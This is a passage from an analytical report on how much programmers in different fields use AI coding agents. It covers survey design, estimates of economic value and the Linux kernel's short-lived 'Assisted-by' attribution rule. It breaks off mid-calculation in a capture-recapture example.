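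Web projects also show above-average signs of agent use in public repositories. GitHub lets owners label their projects with topics, and *Agentic Much?* calculates the share of projects with signs of agent use for each common topic. The average is around 22%. Topics such as React, a popular toolkit for building web pages, lie between that average and about 35%. Angular and Next.js, two other web toolkits, are above 35%, in the same range as projects about AI. Robbes and colleagues leave the reason for future work.

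### Systems programming

C and C++ developers write the largest share of their code entirely by hand, 38% according to JetBrains, compared with about 27% for all professionals. The 38% can't be directly compared with the 54% for web languages, because it measures code that people wrote without AI, while the 54% measures code that agents wrote alone.

The share of C and C++ developers' code that agents write has to be estimated. It is about 36% if JetBrains' three averages for these developers also add up to 112% and their AI-assisted share is the same 38% as everyone's. That would put them 18 or 19 points behind web developers. The true figure could easily be several points higher or lower, but it must be below the 48% to 51% of Java and Python developers, since JetBrains describes C and C++ developers as the least agentic.

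The 38% also includes some game developers, whom JetBrains doesn't separate from systems programmers. Unreal Engine, which GDC found to be the main engine for 42% of game developers, uses C++.

*AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) appears to provide an independent check. The researchers ran a detector on files that changed between January 2022 and mid-2025 in the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. The share classified as AI-written was 45% for TypeScript, 27% for C and 25% for Java.

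The detector is too inaccurate for these shares to mean much. On a test set with equal numbers of human and AI files, it caught 72.2% of the AI files, and 71.6% of the files it flagged really were AI-written. Those two rates imply that it wrongly flagged about 29% of the human files. The correction for a classifier's mistakes, as Daniotti's team applied it to Python, then gives:

| Language | Files flagged as AI | Share after correction |
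|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 45.4% | 39% |
| C# | 45.4% | 38% |
| JavaScript | about 33% | about 10% |
| C | 27.3% | −3% |
| Java | 25.4% | −7% |

The 27% for C is about what the detector would report if people had written every file. The negative shares mean the error rate from the test doesn't apply to real C and Java files, perhaps because the human test files date from 2008 to 2010. If the error rate varies by language, even the ranking is unreliable. Java's last place also conflicts with JetBrains' survey, where Java is in the middle.

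The trend over time raises the same doubt. For static and systems languages, which include C, C++, Rust and Java, the flagged share peaked in the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and fell to about 19% in early 2023. Wang and colleagues attribute this to early enthusiasm followed by caution. A simpler explanation is that people wrote many of the flagged files.

Visible traces of agent use provide stronger evidence. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes and colleagues found below-average adoption in topics such as Linux, game engines, network protocols and OpenGL (a standard for drawing graphics). But only a handful of topics had adoption rates between 7% and 10%, and none of the larger topics was close to zero. So systems projects lag behind web projects, but many of them use agents.

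The lag nearly disappears among projects that have adopted agents. Robbes and colleagues measured the share of commits with an agent's mark in these projects. The median across programming languages is 7.8%, and C, C++ and Rust are close to it, which surprised them. Systems projects seem to be slower to adopt agents but then use them about as much as other projects do. JetBrains' averages include developers who barely use agents, so if fewer C and C++ developers had adopted them, their average share of agent-written code would be lower.

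### Projects that restrict AI code

Some systems projects forbid or restrict AI-generated contributions. The council of Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned them in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethical concerns. A month later NetBSD, another operating system, began to presume that code from language models is "tainted", meaning of doubtful legal origin, and to require its core team's written approval before anyone commits it. QEMU, a program that imitates one computer on another, adopted a policy in 2025 of declining contributions that its maintainers believe contain AI output.

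By contrast, the guidelines for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, allow AI assistance but hold a human contributor responsible for the result. Only a person may add the sign-off line that certifies the right to submit the code. The guidelines also ask contributors to name the AI tool in a line that begins "Assisted-by".

These rules affect both what programmers do and what researchers can detect. A search only for agents listed as co-authors would miss a kernel commit that follows the guidelines exactly. In a project with a ban, anyone who secretly uses an agent will remove its marks, so researchers can't judge from an absence of traces how well the ban works.

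Traces of agent use vary widely between organisations, even without considering bans. In *Agentic Much?*, 12% of all projects have agent files or mention them in their ignore lists. This was true of two of the Rust organisation's 52 projects, two of Kubernetes' 50 and three of HashiCorp's 132, but 26% of Microsoft's 938. Kubernetes and HashiCorp both make cloud software, mostly in Go, and Go developers are among the heaviest users of agents in JetBrains' survey. The low figures for Kubernetes and HashiCorp must therefore reflect the organisations' habits or rules more than the language.

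### Why the fields differ

Researchers and programmers offer several explanations, of varying strength, for the gap between fields. One is that models are worse at systems languages, which was probably truer in 2024 than it is now. Agents moved Bun from one systems language to another in 11 days, although Bun had an unusually thorough set of tests. The similar commit shares for C, C++ and Rust also suggest that agents are useful there, but these shares are weaker evidence than they appear because projects where agents perform badly may never adopt them and so never enter the comparison.

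Less popular languages don't all have low AI adoption, which suggests that a shortage of training examples isn't the main obstacle. In Robbes's data, Kotlin and Julia have higher shares of AI-assisted commits than the typical language, while Svelte and GraphQL, both web technologies, have lower shares.

Project age is a better explanation for the web's lead. Project files show signs of agents in 26% of the youngest tenth of projects (about a year old or less) and 8% of the oldest tenth (more than ten years old). Operating systems and graphics libraries tend to be old, and many web projects are new. *Agentic Much?* doesn't compare topics among projects of the same age, so it's unclear how much of the web's lead comes from age.

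Adoption of agents rises from 7% among the smallest tenth of projects, by lines of code, to about 16% among the largest, perhaps partly because larger projects have more contributors. But among projects that adopt agents, the larger ones have a smaller share of commits marked as involving them, so size may limit how much work people hand over.

Testing is a plausible obstacle to using agents in systems and game programming. An agent can run and check a website's code on one computer in seconds. A driver may need a physical device, and a mistake can freeze the machine the agent is running on. A game's code can run without errors while a jump still feels wrong, which only a player can judge. The embedded-device programmer at the San Francisco summit still had agents write a good part of the code, so the difficulty slows people down but doesn't stop them. No study has yet separated the effect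 of testing difficulty from that of age.

Secrecy can be tested more directly in games. GDC found that 16% of respondents work at companies that ban generative AI entirely, and that another 6% may use only their company's own tools. If everyone under a full ban obeys it, 43% of the remaining respondents use generative AI, compared with 36% of all respondents. Full bans would then account for about seven points, a small part of the difference between games and web development.

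Attitudes to AI probably matter more. The share of GDC's respondents who think generative AI harms the industry rose from 18% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. GDC advises against comparing years because it redesigned the survey for 2026. However, the redesign is unlikely to have caused the rise, because it added more business staff, who are more favourable to AI. Among programmers, 59% think the effect is negative. In about 30% of the written answers on when to use AI, respondents rejected it for any purpose, although GDC used an AI tool to sort those answers.

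People who dislike AI sometimes use it anyway. An artist in Ukraine told GDC that AI is theft but that refusing to use it would mean getting fired. Web developers also worry about their jobs, according to Greif, but their use of AI still doubled. Much of the hostility in games concerns art and writing, and some respondents who opposed AI for those uses accepted it for code. The 36% may therefore understate how willing game programmers are to use it.

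People may also hide their use. One game designer in California told GDC, "I don't tell anyone how I use AI, for fear of backlash." The survey was anonymous, which should have encouraged honesty. If a fifth of users still answered no, the true share of users would be 45%. If everyone under a company ban also obeyed it, 54% of the remaining respondents would be users.

GDC's figures give an indirect sign that some people use AI without telling their colleagues. About 35% of people who don't use AI themselves said that their company or department does. Since 52% of all respondents said this, about 82% of the AI users must have said it too, assuming everyone answered both questions. The other 18% use AI at companies that, as far as they know, don't. Some of them may be freelancers or work alone, but others may not have told anyone.

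The gap in AI adoption between web and systems programming seems to come mainly from the age of the code and the difficulty of testing, with model ability now a minor cause. Hostility to AI in the games industry is well documented, but without an adoption figure for game programmers, it isn't clear that they lag behind web programmers.

### How the mix of fields moves a headline

If fields differ, a survey's result depends on how many people it reaches in each, even when every answer is accurate. Suppose that agents write 55% of the code in web programming, 35% in systems programming and 30% in games. These figures are invented, though the first two are close to the JetBrains estimates. Three surveys ask the same question of different mixtures of people:

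| Where the survey recruits | Web | Systems | Games | Headline average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A web developers' newsletter | 80% | 10% | 10% | 50.5% |
| A general programming site | 40% | 30% | 30% | 41.5% |
| A games conference | 10% | 40% | 50% | 34.5% |

The headline figures differ by 16 points, although nobody works differently from one survey to the next. The mix of respondents can also reverse a trend. Suppose that agents' share rises by five points in every field over the next year, while the first survey starts recruiting through the general programming site. Its average falls from 50.5% to 46.5%, and someone who saw only the averages would conclude that programmers were turning away from agents.

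Weighting by field would fix this if anyone knew how many programmers work in each. JetBrains weights by programming language, which helps, but developers in different fields can share a language, as C++ is used for both games and car brakes. JetBrains's results suggest that moving ten percentage points of the sample from TypeScript to C++ developers lowers the average agent-written share by about two points.

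A weighted average can't be higher than its highest component, which limits how much the mix of programmers can explain. With rates between about 36% and 55%, no choice of languages could shift JetBrains' average by more than 19 points. The gap between Stack Overflow's 50% and JetBrains' 90% for weekly use of agents is 40 points. For mix alone to produce that gap, at least 90% of some large group of programmers would have to use agents weekly, and no more than 50% of another. Stack Overflow's breakdown by job shows no such split among ordinary developers.

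## What forecasters and policymakers infer

Economists and officials usually want adoption figures so they can estimate how much AI will raise output or change jobs. Adoption is only one of the numbers they multiply to get that estimate.

### From use to economic effect

A simple version of the calculation is

yearly value = W × b × i × g × p

- W is yearly spending on the tasks that AI affects, usually wages.
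- b is breadth, the share of that spending that goes to people who use AI.
- i is intensity, the share of those people's work that they do with AI.
- g is the gain per use, the extra output on that work.
- p is the pass-through, the share of the gain left after later stages such as review, testing and sales.

Suppose a country spends $500 billion a year on programming. AI users earn 80% of it and do 40% of their work with AI, which raises output on that work by 25%. AI then affects $160 billion of work and adds $40 billion of output. If later stages absorb half of the gain, $20 billion is left.

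Because the terms are multiplied together, an error in breadth changes the estimate by the same proportion. If true breadth is 50% instead of 80%, the estimate falls to $12.5 billion. Replacing JetBrains' 90% for weekly agent use with Stack Overflow's 50% would cut any estimate based on it by 44%. The error is probably larger in practice, since a survey that attracts too many AI users is likely to attract too many heavy users as well. If intensity in the example is also 25% instead of 40%, the estimate falls below $8 billion.

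Analysts can also make the mistake of multiplying the 90% adoption figure by JetBrains' 47% average for code written by agents. That average already includes developers whose agents write almost none of their code, so multiplying would count non-users twice.

Extrapolating from programmers to the whole economy adds a separate error. Suppose programming accounts for 5% of wages, and AI raises programmers' output by 10% and everyone else's by 1%. The gain for the economy is 1.45%, so applying the programmers' 10% to everyone would give an estimate almost seven times too high. Real differences in use are large enough to make this error a serious risk. Allen reports that 35% of the executives in the Atlanta Fed's survey used AI for an hour a week or less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) acknowledge in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that software is by far the most advanced application of generative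 AI, and that estimates from it may not hold elsewhere.

### Daniotti's dollar estimates

Daniotti and colleagues, whose classifier put the AI share of US Python functions at about 30% in a 2025 preprint, also converted that share into a dollar value. They combined task descriptions for almost 900 occupations with average earnings, and estimated that the US spends $400 billion to $600 billion a year on wages for coding, including coding by scientists and analysts as well as by professional programmers.

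The team then compared how many commits each developer made in different quarters, allowing for trends that affected everyone. Moving from no AI code to 30% was associated with 2.4% more commits. Multiplying 2.4% by the wage bill gives $9.6 billion to $14.4 billion a year.

Replacing the 2.4% with gains from randomised trials gives $64 billion to $96 billion. Two laboratory experiments found that people with AI finished programming tasks 21% and 55% faster. The team multiplied each figure by the 30% share of AI code to get 6.3% and 16.5%. The third estimate, 26%, comes from Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), who pooled experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. The average of the three is about 16%.

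The preprint didn't multiply the 26% by the share of AI code. There is a case for this, because Cui and colleagues measured all the tasks that users of the assistant completed, however much they relied on it. But the 26% applies only to people who used the tool, so applying it to the entire wage bill assumes that everyone who writes code uses it. Multiplying it by 30%, like the other estimates, would lower the average to about 10% and the value to between $41 billion and $61 billion. The 26% is also imprecise, with a plausible range of about 6% to 46%.

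Daniotti and colleagues (2026) revised the dollar figures for the version in *Science*:

| | 2025 preprint | 2026 published version |
|---|---|---|
| Coding wages per year | $400–600 billion | $637–1,063 billion |
| Value, using the team's own gain in commits | $9.6–14.4 billion (2.4%) | $23–38 billion (3.6%) |
| The same, if only Python code gains | Not given | $4–6 billion |
| Value, using other studies of commits and pull requests | $33–49 billion (8.2%) | Not given |
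| Value, using trials of task speed | $64–96 billion (16%) | $38–167 billion (6.0–15.7%) |

The estimate based on the team's own data more than doubled between versions, even though the adoption figure fell from 30% to 29%. The increase came entirely from a larger wage bill and a larger gain.

The choice of productivity estimate matters more here than the adoption figure. In the preprint, switching from the team's own productivity estimate to the one from the trials multiplies the result by almost seven. Raising the AI share from 30% to 100%, the maximum, would multiply it by 3.3.

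The lower estimate is also partly protected against errors in measuring adoption. If the classifier had reported double everyone's true AI share, the regression would have given half as much gain per percentage point, and the two errors would cancel. The trial-based estimate lacks this protection because its gain comes from trials rather than the regression. Random errors, which put some developers too high and others too low, don't cancel this way. They make the gain look too small, and the team's estimates rise substantially when it corrects for them.

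The average gain also obscures a difference between early-career and senior developers. The team found no significant gain among early-career developers, but estimated a 6.2% increase in commits among senior developers. Newcomers to GitHub use AI for more of their code than veterans do, so anyone who ranked the groups by adoption would have wrongly expected newcomers to gain more.

All these figures value an extra commit or a saved hour at its old cost. If AI makes code cheaper, buyers gain and programmers lose, and the value at old wages is no longer the right total. Daniotti and colleagues calculate that this mainly affects the upper end of their range. They conclude that the value is probably at least tens of billions of dollars a year, which seems fair for the end of 2024, though the Python-only figure is lower. Replacing the 29% with JetBrains' 47% for mid-2026 would raise the $23–38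 billion estimate to about $37–62 billion, but this assumes that code from agents brings the same gain as code from 2024 chatbots, which is doubtful.

### What later stages absorb

Daniotti's calculation does not include pass-through. Demirer and colleagues estimated it by following more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using public activity and Microsoft's private records of who used GitHub Copilot. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active one year earlier, when hidden AI use was rarer, and compared the two developers' output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

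They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. The table gives the measured gains, with a model's predictions for autocomplete:

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | All three generations, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | Starting point | About 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 290% |
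| Commits | 36% | 30% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 30% |

The model treats each stage as a combination of what arrives from the stage before and human effort, which stays fixed. If output at one stage grows by a factor G, output at the next grows by

(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 and 0.25 in the formula are the weights on incoming work and on human effort. The exponent of −3 comes from a separate estimate of how easily one can replace the other. That estimate is also 0.25, where zero would mean not at all. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula gives 1.54 for files, a gain of 54%. Putting 1.54 back into the formula gives 1.30 for commits, and the rest of the table repeats this step. If code became unlimited, G⁻³ would fall to zero and the next stage would grow by only 59%.

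Demirer and colleagues chose the model's two parameters to fit these same measurements, so the close match doesn't independently test the model. People can use time saved on typing to do more reviewing, but the model assumes they don't. It also underestimates the effect of agents, because agents help with later stages such as commits and pull requests. The bottleneck may therefore ease as agents take on more of the process.

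The 180% figure overstates growth in total activity because it averages each person's percentage change, and the least active developers had the largest changes. For agents that work alongside the programmer, commits rose 217% in the least active quarter of developers and 62% in the most active. Weighting each group by its previous number of commits lowers the combined 180% to roughly 100%.

Some of the remaining gain may come from the timing of adoption, since people try new tools when they are busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a packaging tool without AI, were still making 23% more commits months later. That is far below the 109% gain for agents that work alongside the programmer, so timing is unlikely to explain most of that gain.

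The team also checked whether more software reached users. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new Chrome extensions roughly doubled from their 2023 level. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months stayed flat or fell, and the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%.

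Either the extra apps aren't very good, or people can't find them among so many others, and the data can't distinguish the two. App stores also leave out software that companies write for their own use. Flat downloads are good evidence that AI has not yet produced a wave of popular new apps, but weak evidence about its effect on programmers at banks or hospitals.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The firm put no limit on AI spending. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, meeting the target in the tenth month.

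AI probably accounts for only part of the doubling. He et al. compared each developer with coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46. Stricter comparisons, using only coworkers who had not yet adopted AI, reduced the estimated average increase after adoption from 42% to about 14%. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact effect remains uncertain.

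The share of developers using AI is a poor guide to the output gain at this firm. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. A formula that assumes the same gain for every user would be wrong here even with perfect adoption data. The gain also varied with the age of the code, as AI adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

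Reviewers took on much of the extra work. Pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers filled the gap. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, but that measure wouldn't show whether code that works today will be hard to maintain in two years.

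As output rose, spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. He and his colleagues regard the firm as closer to an upper bound than to an average company, because it was so willing to pay and experiment.

### Which figure officials choose

Allen's Federal Reserve note recommends the Census survey for measuring the share of businesses that use AI, the Real-Time Population Survey for the share of workers who use it, and the executives' survey as an upper bound on access to AI at work.

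Finance and professional services lead in surveys of both firms and workers. The Census survey found that about 30% of financial firms and 33% of professional services firms used AI. In the survey of workers, 63% of those in finance and 62% of those in professional services used generative AI at work. A policymaker deciding where to look first for effects on jobs would pick the same sectors from either survey.

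The link between firm size and AI use is less certain. Large firms lead in both business surveys, but when executives reported on language models alone, all the size groups below the largest had similar rates. The evidence that small firms are falling behind is therefore weaker for language models than for AI in general.

The two surveys also differ on whether adoption is speeding up. Growth in the old Census series slowed in the second quarter of 2025, while workers' use of generative AI grew faster in the quarter to November 2025 than in any earlier quarter on record. Both may be right, since the dates differ, but officials who had only one survey could have reached opposite conclusions, depending on which one it was.

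Allen asks whether spending on AI infrastructure is sustainable, and suggests that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify it. The concentration of spending among a few of Ramp's customers supports this. Counting adopters can't answer Allen's question, so officials considering it should look at intensity of use and spending, even if adoption isn't widespread.

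### Do insiders live in a bubble?

Some forecasts don't start from measured adoption at all. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 members of its own staff. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compare the answers in *The AI expectations gap*:

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
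| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of my working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% among workers | 75% |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

Staff at AI companies and the public largely agreed about what AI can already do. This counts against the simplest version of the bubble claim, because if working at an AI company distorted people's view of the technology, staff would probably also rate today's systems more highly than the public does.

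The last row of the table complicates that agreement, because time saved is also a fact about the present. Staff may really save more time, since they can use models before the public does and much of their work is programming. They may also overestimate the time they save, as the developers in METR's first trial did. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and the survey can't separate these causes.

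Staff can also be right about their own jobs but wrong to generalise to other people's. The public may reason in the same way. People who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and this link is about equally strong in both groups. Sacher and colleagues infer that the groups share a view of how the labour market works but have different experiences of AI.

Those differences greatly affect forecasts. When Sacher and colleagues fed the responses into Anthropic's economic model, the median US adult's answers implied 5.4% growth in gross domestic product in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1%. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to the gap. Even the lower figure is about double the usual US rate, so the model's absolute growth figures should be treated with caution. As in Daniotti's calculation, the result depends mostly on the gain per use,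 which people are known to judge badly.

Outsiders can check insiders' work to some extent. The research group Epoch AI examined contributions to the public repository for OpenAI's Codex and found that on a small but growing fraction of working days, one contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Epoch AI treats this as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

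### Real barriers or a faulty measure?

Official figures for AI use look low compared with what programmers report, and gains in final output look small compared with gains in code. One explanation is that firms face real barriers. The company that He and colleagues studied had a clear target and unlimited tools, and still needed ten months. Old code and a shortage of reviewers slowed it down, and most firms also have plenty of old code and are at least as short of reviewers. The benefits of earlier technologies also spread slowly. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Computers raised productivity only where firms also reorganised work and trained people.

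The opposing view is that the statistics miss much of what is happening, as the old Census question missed much office work. Demirer and colleagues checked public traces against GitHub's internal records for November 2025 and found that the traces identified only 24.2% of the people using autonomous agents. Research is also published late. Their study came out in May 2026, but all the adopters in it had started by December 2025.

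Miscounting AI users can't explain the weak results in software, because everyone in Demirer's treated group had adopted AI and their releases still rose far less than their commits. Barriers after the code-writing stage are the better explanation, although gains inside private companies may not be measured. Faulty measurement probably explains more in the rest of the economy, where the Census rate and workers' own reports are far apart.

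Undercounting AI adoption can lead forecasters to overestimate the gains still to come. Suppose AI has raised an industry's output by 2%. If 20% of its workers use AI, each user has gained 10% on average, and a forecaster might expect a total gain of 10% once everyone uses it. If the true share is 40%, each user has gained only 5%, and universal use would bring a total gain of 5%. The higher adoption estimate therefore lowers the forecast, unless output has been undercounted too.

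## Designs that would measure diffusion better

Recruitment probably causes the largest error in developer surveys, and weighting can't remove it. The remedies below range from changing the questionnaire to passing new laws or getting the consent of rival companies.

### Drawing programmers at random

A statistical agency whose employment records include occupations could use them to survey a random sample of programmers. Enthusiasm for AI would then have no effect on who receives the questionnaire, though it could still affect who returns it.

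Suppose an agency contacts 3,000 programmers and 900 reply, 81% of whom use AI. The 900 chose to reply, so the 81% could be badly skewed. But the agency has a list of the 2,100 who didn't reply, so it can pick 200 of them at random and follow up with phone calls and payments. If 60% of the 200 use AI, the estimate for everyone is 0.3 × 81% + 0.7 × 60%, or about 66%, with a margin of error of about five points. A company that recruits through advertisements can't do this, because it has no list of the people who saw the advertisement and ignored it. In practice some of the 200 would also refuse, which would bring back some of the original error.

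The main cost is the follow-up. The agency would also need legal permission to use the records this way, and it would still miss freelancers, students and hobbyists.

General worker surveys are a cheaper option, since they already recruit people to answer questions about work rather than AI, but they include few programmers. Computing and mathematical occupations make up about 4% of US jobs, so a survey of 5,000 to 6,000 people, like the Real-Time Population Survey, would include at most 240 people in them. That gives a margin of error of five to seven percentage points. Pooling a year of quarterly surveys would halve it, but would also average over a year in which use may have changed a lot. Paying to recruit extra programmers would be better, and only the survey's funders would have to agree.

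### Logs and answers from the same people

Surveys also depend on memory. JetBrains' study of editor logs couldn't check what people remembered against what they did, because its logs and survey covered different people. A better study would collect both from the same people, with their consent.

Linking people's survey answers to their logs is not enough if the two measure different things. Sergeyuk and colleagues say their survey and logs measure different constructs. The survey asked how often people used code from external sources, such as libraries and AI suggestions, while the logs counted pastes from outside the editor. Someone who accepts more AI suggestions but pastes no more than before could correctly answer "more often" while the log shows no change. Researchers can check answers to a question such as "On how many of the last seven days did an agent edit your files?" against a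 log.

A small group whose survey answers are linked to their usage logs can be used to correct a large survey. Suppose 300 people from a random sample agree to share logs. Of the 200 who report using agents weekly, 170 (85%) have logs that show weekly use. Of the 100 who report no weekly use, 10 (10%) have logs that show it. If 70% of the full sample report weekly use, the corrected estimate of weekly use is 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 10%, or 62.5%.

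People who agree to share logs may be unusual, and programmers who handle confidential code are likely to refuse. Because everyone answers the survey questions, researchers can at least compare the answers of people who agreed with those of people who refused.

The logs also have to cover every tool. An editor's records miss an agent that runs in a separate window, and a vendor's records miss its rivals' tools. A small program on the programmer's machine could record which tools ran and for how long, without storing any code. Employers would have to allow it on work computers, but they shouldn't see the results, or staff may change how they use the tools to look good.

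### Asking both versions of a question

When an organisation changes a survey question, it can keep asking a random half of its respondents the old version for a while. The difference between the two halves' answers is the effect of the wording, because both halves answer at the same time and respondents don't choose their version.

The Census Bureau gets around 20,000 answers in each two-week round. If it had split one round in November 2025, it could have measured the jump from about 10% to 17% with an error of roughly one percentage point. Splitting six rounds would also have given usable results for large sectors, which matters because the effect was much bigger in manufacturing than in professional services.

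The October 2026 revision changed both the name of the technology and the list of examples. Separating their effects would take four versions of the form: old name with old examples, old name with new examples, new name with old examples, and new name with new examples. The bureau wouldn't need more respondents, because it could use the same firms for both comparisons. It would compare the half that saw the old name with the half that saw the new one, about 10,000 firms each, and then regroup the firms by which examples they saw.

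Splitting the sample reduces precision somewhat, since the margin of error for each version is about 1.4 times as large as it would be for the whole sample. Stack Overflow could easily have accepted that in 2026, when over 14,000 people answered its rewritten question about trust, and it would not have needed anyone's permission. The Census Bureau would probably need the White House to agree before it could print the old name on any form, because the new one came by executive order.

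The Census supplement used a related design, asking the same firms about several definitions of AI use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that some firms had workers using AI without formal adoption, while others had adopted it without workers using it in their tasks. Because all the answers came from the same firms, differences in sampling can't explain the mismatch.

### Publishing the spread

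An average hides how use varies between people. Suppose every programmer in one field has agents write 40% of their code, while in a second field, 40% of programmers have agents write all of their code and the rest write everything by hand. Both fields average 40%, but their gains could differ greatly if heavy users benefit far more than light ones, as they did at the firm that He and colleagues studied.

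For each subfield, surveyors could publish the share of people at each level of use and the number of respondents. JetBrains splits professionals into agentic, mixed and manual coders, but doesn't break the results down by subfield. For firms, the Census supplement found that 57% of those using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, which is more informative than the overall adoption rate of 18%.

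Surveys could report how many developers in each subfield fall into each band of usage intensity. This would separate breadth of use from intensity, and readers could see when a headline figure has changed only because the mix of respondents did. The design needs no outside cooperation, but it does need more respondents. A margin of error of five points requires about 385 answers per subfield, so if game programmers are 5% of a sample, the survey needs 7,700 people or a special effort to recruit game programmers. Very small groups also raise privacy problems, since colleagues might recognise the only person in a band.

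### A standard line for AI in commits

Methods for finding attribution traces could also improve. Researchers currently rely on long lists of search rules that go out of date as agents change. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* proposes a shared list that volunteers keep current. This approach needs few resources, but researchers can only use it to find the marks that agents already leave.

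Khosravani and Mockus want a standard way to credit AI in Git, the software that most projects use to record commits, modeled on the "Signed-off-by" line that Linux contributors already add. A standard line would make it much clearer whether a commit that mentions AI was made with it. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 13,617 commits that mentioned AI tools and found that only 31% credited AI with the work. Another 68% just mentioned a tool, as in "add Copilot support".

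Projects already have incompatible rules on disclosing AI use. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined 281 AI policies in popular open-source projects and found that 137 require disclosure, 131 give no guidance on it and 13 say it isn't required. The project behind FreeCAD, a design program, asks for disclosure in both the pull request and the commits. The makers of agents would have to adopt one disclosure format, and code-hosting sites would have to preserve the disclosure line when a project squashes its commits.

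#### The Linux trial

Linux kernel developers tried such a standard in 2026 and gave it up within about six months. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, had promised to document a policy but not to enforce it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The resulting "Assisted-by" line, which names the tool and the model version, came out with Linux 7.0 in April.

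In July another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed dropping the requirement. Pinchart (2026) quoted the three reasons in a mailing-list reply: not everyone followed the rule, the lines gave AI companies free advertising, and it wasn't clear why the project wanted the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected in the same discussion that the tag was already useful for many patches. Others wanted to keep the line but remove the product names. In the proposed change *Simplify attribution*, Corbet (2026) reported that at least one maintainer was deleting the lines before accepting patches.

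The tag could have shown how much AI contributed to the kernel, but *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that nobody had published the number as of September. Levin published it a month later to argue for removing the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of 18,533 commits carried the tag, while developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors hadn't heard of the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. Kroah-Hartman now supported removing the tag. By early November, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* page no longer had a section on attribution.

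Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) overstates the change, because the kernel's separate guidance on generated content still stands. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. According to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), they want this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. This makes little difference to reviewers but a large one to researchers, because cover letters are kept in mailing-list archives and not in the project's commit history.

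#### Objections to the standard

An AI line is harder to enforce than "Signed-off-by" because a maintainer can see when a sign-off is missing and refuse the patch, whereas a commit missing its AI line looks exactly like one by somebody who used no AI. Programmers can also switch the line off, and some projects tell their agents to leave it out. The presence of an AI line doesn't prove much either. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) notes that Git doesn't authenticate these lines and anyone can type one.

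Requiring an answer in every commit, even if it is "none", would fix part of this. A blank would then clearly be an omission, which an automatic check could reject. The picoclaw project already asks for something similar in pull requests, with three levels from fully AI-generated to mostly human-written, according to *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026). However, contributors would have to add a line to every commit, and they could still lie.

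Some contributors would have a reason to lie, because disclosing AI use can count against them. Christian Brauner's proposal to shorten the kernel's line describes it as a signal for careful review, so contributors who disclose AI use can expect closer scrutiny than those who hide it. Maintainers can also reject a contribution on suspicion alone. *Agent or Human?* (2026) describes a pull request of 8,770 added lines that a media player's maintainer closed as probably AI-generated. The contributor said that AI had only completed lines of code, and the commits carried no AI signature, so there is no way to tell who was right. The line would therefore undercount AI use most in the communities that welcome it least, which would distort comparisons between communities.

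It also doesn't show how much the person contributed. In a July exchange on the kernel list, a developer suggested adding notes to the line, from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". In the original format, both patches would have carried the same line. Another kernel developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, has had an agent list the stages it helped with, such as design, code generation and tests. This is probably the most useful version for measurement, because it records the kind of work and takes no effort from the programmer. But the agent would be describing its own part, and the programmer might rewrite half of its code afterwards.

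A standard line is worth having for projects that want one, because it would make visible AI use much easier to count, but traces would still give only a lower bound on total use.

### Combining two imperfect measures

*Capture–recapture* can get closer to total adoption by combining attribution traces with survey answers. Biologists use the method to count the fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then estimate the total from the share of marked fish in a second catch.

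Among 1,000 developers, suppose 400 leave traces, 850 report using AI and 380 do both. Of the 400 known from their traces, 95% also reported use. If the survey picks up 95% of all users, then 850 is 95% of the total, and

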